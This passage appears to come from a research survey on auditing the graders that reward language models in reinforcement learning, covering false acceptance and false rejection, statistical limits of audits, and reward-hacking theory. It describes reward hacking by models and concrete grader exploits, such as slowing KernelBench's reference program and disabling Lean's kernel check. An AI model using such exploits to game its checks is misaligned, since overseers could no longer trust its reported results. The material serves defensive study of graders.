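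Hacking can also pass from one model to another, because developers often train a model on transcripts of another model's work before reinforcement learning. In the *Countdown-Code* experiment (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), only 1.2% of those transcripts contained hacks. Two of the six models trained on them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the transcripts that failed a check of true correctness prevented the inherited hacking, but the faulty grader could not have identified those transcripts because it had accepted them all.

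## What the cases have in common and what a passed check establishes

The seven cases differ in what the grader examines and in how researchers decided the correct verdict on each probe. Each method also had errors it could not detect.

| Grader | How the probes got their verdicts | Main error found | What the method could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers of mathematical answers and tool calls | Edits that keep or change the meaning by construction | Rejects correct answers in unexpected formats | How often a real model writes answers in those formats |
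| Unit tests for short programs | The reference solution's output on extra inputs, then a review of the failures | Accepts wrong programs | Mistakes that the reference solution shares |
| SWE-bench Verified tests, given wrong patches | Execution alongside the gold patch | Accepts incomplete or special-cased fixes | Whether a patch that behaves differently is actually wrong |
| SWE-bench Verified and Pro tests, given correct patches | Engineers' and models' reading of the instructions | Rejects fixes that differ in unstated details | Valid solutions that no reviewer or agent thought of |
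| Scripts for terminal tasks | Runs by models told to cheat, sorted by another model, and runs by honest solvers | Accepts faked results | Exploits the attackers missed and honest methods the solvers did not use |
| Language models as judges | Responses with no content or a planted flaw, and stronger judges' verdicts | Accepts empty or partly correct answers | Mistakes that all the judges share |
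| Graders of whole agent runs | Agents that do nothing, altered reference runs and hand-labelled runs | Accepts runs that skip the work | Behaviour that appears only after training against the grader |

The main error in each row partly reflects what the researchers looked for. Attackers told to cheat can reveal only false acceptance, while OpenAI audited tasks that its model often failed, which made it more likely to find false rejection. The two SWE-bench rows describe the same kind of tests, which produce both errors.

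### Repairs that cause the opposite error

Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Hugging Face made its answer checker more flexible so that it would stop rejecting correct answers, and by Ray's rules it then accepted numbers that a response had only mentioned in passing. In the other direction, most of the tests that a model wrote to block Rajan's exploits also rejected the gold patch, and the KernelBench grader that blocked every attack also rejected all honest work.

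This happens because a repair usually starts from a single example, such as one exploit. Many rules would reject that exploit and still accept the reference solution, but they differ in which other attempts they accept. A builder might require a certain function, forbid a library or compare more of the output, and each of these rules could reject a different set of honest attempts.

The trade-off is hard to avoid when a repair only moves a threshold, such as the tolerance for numerical answers. A repair that gives the grader better information can reduce one error without increasing the other. Running the tests for terminal tasks in a separate container more than halved Claude Opus 5's successful attacks without hints, while honest attempts passed about as often as before. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for graders of tool-using agents, where repairs cut the exploit rate from 6.5%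 to 0.8% without changing task success.

### What the grader checks and who wrote it

The cases mostly fit Gupta and Joshi's view that whether a grader errs toward false acceptance or false rejection depends on what it checks and who built it. Text-comparison rules rejected too many correct attempts, while rules that check only a by-product of the work, such as the final state of a database, accepted too many incorrect ones.

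Tests written around one solution can reject other correct solutions and also miss mistakes that their author never made. This would explain why SWE-bench's tests are both too strict and too lenient. However, most of this evidence compares graders for different tasks, so it cannot fully separate the author's influence from the task's.

### What zero successful attacks can rule out

One confirmed exploit proves that a grader has a fault. A series of failed attacks only limits how often such attacks are likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability *s* on each of *n* independent attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, a result of zero successes rules out any *s* for which this chance is below 5%, leaving

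(1 − *s*)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, or approximately *s* ≤ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Rajan's agent attacked 61 scientific tasks once each and never succeeded, so the upper limit on its success rate is 3/61, or about 5%. This limit applies only to that agent's average across similar tasks. Individual tasks could be much more vulnerable. If the agent could exploit each of five of these tasks 40% of the time, it would still fail on all five about 8% of the time.

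The limit is also weak evidence of how many of the graders have faults, because the agent failed even against graders that had proved loose by accepting damaged outputs.

More attempts help little if the attacker never comes up with the right exploit. The grader in KernelBench calculates a program's speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the new program's. On one task, attackers that could read the grader's code slowed the reference program down, producing a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Zhong and colleagues saw this exploit twice in the runs with access to the code, but never in 49 attempts without it. The 3/*n* rule would put the rate for attackers without access below about 6%, although the exploit works without access.

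The attempts also have to be independent. A model often repeats the same idea on the same task, so 61 attempts at one task provide much less information about a benchmark than one attempt at each of 61 tasks.

### Why training finds what a sample misses

Training involves far more attempts than a typical audit, and it reinforces whatever earns a reward. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims. Their run went through 3,506 claims four times, with four attempts at each claim per pass, or about 56,000 attempts in total.

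If the untrained model produces some exploit once in 10,000 attempts, the exploit would appear five or six times on average in a run of that length, even if the model's behaviour never changed. A random sample of 177 attempts would have less than a 2% chance of including it. Once the exploit earns a reward that other attempts in its group do not, GRPO makes it more likely, so the audit's sample no longer represents later attempts.

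A grader's error rates are averages over the attempts it receives, so they can change even if the grader stays the same. Xin's SymPy-based checker accepted 16% of answers that were off by one, but that average depended on how many reference answers were 10,000 or more. On a dataset where every reference answer was that large, the same code would accept every off-by-one answer.

Changes in the model can have the same effect. Some training methods have no answer key and reward whichever answer is most common in the group. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

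Error rates do not always get worse during training. In the MBPP training experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), lenient tests produced about the same share of apparent false acceptances throughout. Gupta and Joshi treat the decline in accuracy as a hypothesis for graders that use a reference answer, because the main evidence comes from a judge that had no reference answers and was tested outside training.

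### Checking verdicts on a model's own outputs

Zouak and colleagues made each false claim by removing one condition from a true theorem. For each claim, a Python program checks whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. A language model wrote these programs, which use simplifications that could fail on unusual inputs. The researchers gave up on writing unit tests for the programs because judging the source code was slow and subjective. Instead, they checked the programs' verdicts on 177 answers from their trained models.

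One of the researchers judged each answer independently of the program and agreed with 99 of its 101 acceptances and 74 of its 76 rejections. The 2 out of 101 is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, although the paper calls it a false acceptance rate. This share may be more useful to a trainer than a false acceptance rate, because it estimates how much of the reward goes to wrong answers. With only two mistakes, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%.

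The false rejection rate depends on how often the program accepts answers. If it accepts half of them, 2 mistakes in 76 rejections imply that it rejects about 2.6% of correct answers. If it accepts only 10%, the same audit implies a false rejection rate of about 19%.

Checking real outputs covers mistakes that a tester might never think to construct. But this audit relied on one person, and a sample of this size would probably miss a rare exploit. Li and colleagues, whose tasks include rebuilding the gear program, used two reviewers, but had them check constructed probes instead of real outputs. The reviewers judged 200 probes without knowing the expected verdicts and agreed on 96% before settling their differences. They found two false acceptances and two false rejections by the grader. They also disagreed with four of the verdicts the researchers had assigned, so the expected verdicts for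 constructed probes need checking too.

### Three questions about a grader

A grader can pass such an audit and still reward the wrong thing. Builders need to answer three separate questions:

1. Does the grader implement its specification?
2. Does the specification match the task as written?
3. Does the task as written capture what its designer wants?

Probes are best at finding implementation errors, because the specification determines the correct verdict. They are less useful for checking whether the specification matches the written task, because someone first has to decide what the instructions require. They do little to show whether the task captures the designer's aim, because the probes are usually judged against the task itself.

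The four disputed verdicts in Zouak and colleagues' audit involve different kinds of fault. In two of them, the program accepted an invalid counterexample. Zouak and colleagues write that no case came from an incorrect program, which is hard to reconcile with these two, since the program is supposed to check counterexamples.

Both wrong rejections occurred because the grader did not match the task. In one, the instructions used a shorter name for a matrix than the one the program recognised, so the program rejected a valid answer. In the other, the researchers removed a condition from a claim, but the claim was still true. The model correctly answered that there was no counterexample, but the grader treated every claim as false and rejected the answer.

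Rajan found a similar mismatch in SWE-smith, the collection of agent runs. In 15 cases, the trained model's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch. Comparing the two patches showed that they differed, but only reading the issue showed which one fitted it better.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Formal mathematics comes closest to guaranteeing that the grader implements its specification. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a core program called the kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement.

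Faults can still occur in the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without an ordinary kernel check. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, one of Rajan's attacks passed a task by using a custom command that switched off the kernel's check.

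A working kernel also does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. In the five benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited, one formal version of a linear algebra exercise left out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. An earlier version of another problem contained contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Lean's arithmetic can also change a problem's meaning, because it defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 as 0.

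Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across 10,318 problems, with 398 proven faults. These figures do not give an error rate, because the total counts several versions of the same benchmark separately. About half of the proven faults came from one benchmark, ProverBench, mostly because its files declared statements as axioms, which Lean assumes to be true.

Such faults can make a grader err in either direction. A model can earn the reward by proving an easier result if the formal statement is too weak, and no model can earn it if the statement is unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults. Two models had solved none of these problems before the corrections. Afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two.

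Finding a difference in meaning requires comparing the formal statement with the original. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so people would have to review many false alarms.

Careful human review can also miss errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalised and reviewed 50 theorems, which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited. The audits led to corrections in 11 of the formal versions. They also showed that, for seven other theorems, the published paper had omitted an assumption. The assumption was usually trivial, but the theorem was false without it, so a formal version that matched the paper exactly would also have been false.

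An unexpectedly easy success can also expose a mismatch. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of Erdős problem 124. Nobody had noticed that this version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### What the task leaves out

A grader can grade a clear task correctly and still miss something the designer wants. Zouak and colleagues trained a model only on claims that were supposed to be false. After the model had learned to imitate counterexamples, it recognised none of 347 true theorems as true with the training prompt, down from 27% before training.

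The researchers then used reinforcement learning with two rewards based on the same checking programs. One gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, and the other gave credit only for violating the conclusion. Over four runs each, the models found valid counterexamples for 49% and 46% of the test claims, so the two rewards seemed about equally good. But the models trained with partial credit recognised 33% of the true theorems, compared with 66% for the others. The audit of 177 verdicts could not reveal this difference, because it covered only claims that were supposed to be false.

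In software, the gap may be between resolving an issue and writing code that a project would want to keep. A patch can resolve the issue and pass fair tests of the program's behaviour but still duplicate existing code or be hard to maintain. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, judges a patch by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This standard covers more of what a project wants, but maintainers can disagree, and a grader built to predict their decisions would need its own audit.

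### When one reward can stand in for another

Some limits on imperfect rewards are mathematical. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) consider a set of policies and two reward functions, such as a grader's reward and the designer's intended reward. They call the pair of functions hackable if there are two policies in the set that the functions rank in opposite orders. Switching from one of these policies to the other would then raise the grader's reward but lower the intended reward.

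Their main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the expected reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. Under these conditions, if two reward functions are not hackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies in the same order.

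This follows because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Expected reward under either function is therefore linear in the same frequencies. If the two functions' weights point in different directions, some small change to the policy will raise one sum and lower the other.

The theorem sets a strict requirement, which a grader can fail through a single false acceptance. A policy that always submits the wrongly accepted attempt gets a reward of 1 from the grader, but the intended reward is 0. Another policy submits a correct, accepted attempt half the time and a wrong, rejected one the other half, so its average is 0.5 under both rewards. The first policy therefore ranks higher under the grader's reward, although it should rank lower. A single false rejection can cause the same kind of reversal.

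Considering only policies that already score well on the grader does not avoid the problem, because that set still contains an open set. More rewards can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. If every room is worth 1 to the owner, a reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. It becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 and is worth 1.9, so switching to cleaning only the attic raises the score to 1 but lowers the worth to 1.

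Skalse and colleagues also state that, for any finite set of policies, there is always a useful reward function that ranks the policies differently from the intended one but is not hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the designer prefers one, a second reward function can only agree, disagree or treat them as equal. Even the corrected result guarantees only that a suitable reward function exists, and a particular grader may not provide it.

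The main theorem may not apply to language models. There are far more possible long texts than parameters in any model, so the set of policies a model can reach may not contain an open set. For infinite sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example in which a useful unhackable reward exists and another in which their candidate fails.

The definition also counts reversals between policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. This definition covers only rewards that correlate with the intended reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises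 it does worse than the reference policy on the intended reward.

This comparison distinguishes two of the faulty graders for decimal sums when it is applied to the trained models. Training with the grader that accepted any response containing "Certainly" still made the Qwen model far better at the sums, while training with the one that accepted "python" made it worse. Limiting training can therefore make an imperfect grader usable, but the builder still has to check the resulting model with a separate grader.

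### What an audit should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because studies often leave out details that readers need to interpret the results. Xin and Rajan make similar recommendations from their own audits. The cases suggest that a report should include at least the following:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The grader's version, settings and runtime environment | Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the equivalent answers |
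| Coverage, with crashes and timeouts counted separately | A checker can appear less lenient because it parses fewer formats |
| Both error rates, with the counts behind them | Readers can mistake a share of tasks or rejections for a false rejection rate |
| The attacker's model, access, number of attempts and repeated runs | Rajan's rate for the same 49 tasks ranged from 22.4% to 57.8% |
| The honest pass rate for the same version of the grader | A grader that rejects everything also blocks every attack |
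| Results on the model's own outputs, early and late in training | The model can move towards attempts that the grader gets wrong |

The report should also say who decided the intended verdicts and how often reviewers disagreed. Rajan's first model reviewer judged 60 rewarded SWE-smith patches wrong. A second model agreed on 56 of those and marked another 32 as wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough. No person labelled these cases, so the true rate may fall outside this range.

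Inconclusive cases need their own count so that readers can see how many passes are uncertain. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can fix software issues with machine-checked proofs. Its audit sorts results into five groups: real violations, complaints about something the task does not require, complaints that other runs could not reproduce, inconclusive runs, and searches that found nothing. Only a real violation lowers a grade, so an inconclusive run counts as a pass.

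An audit that finds no exploits should also report the upper limit on its attacker's success rate and the results of any other method used, such as damaging the reference outputs.
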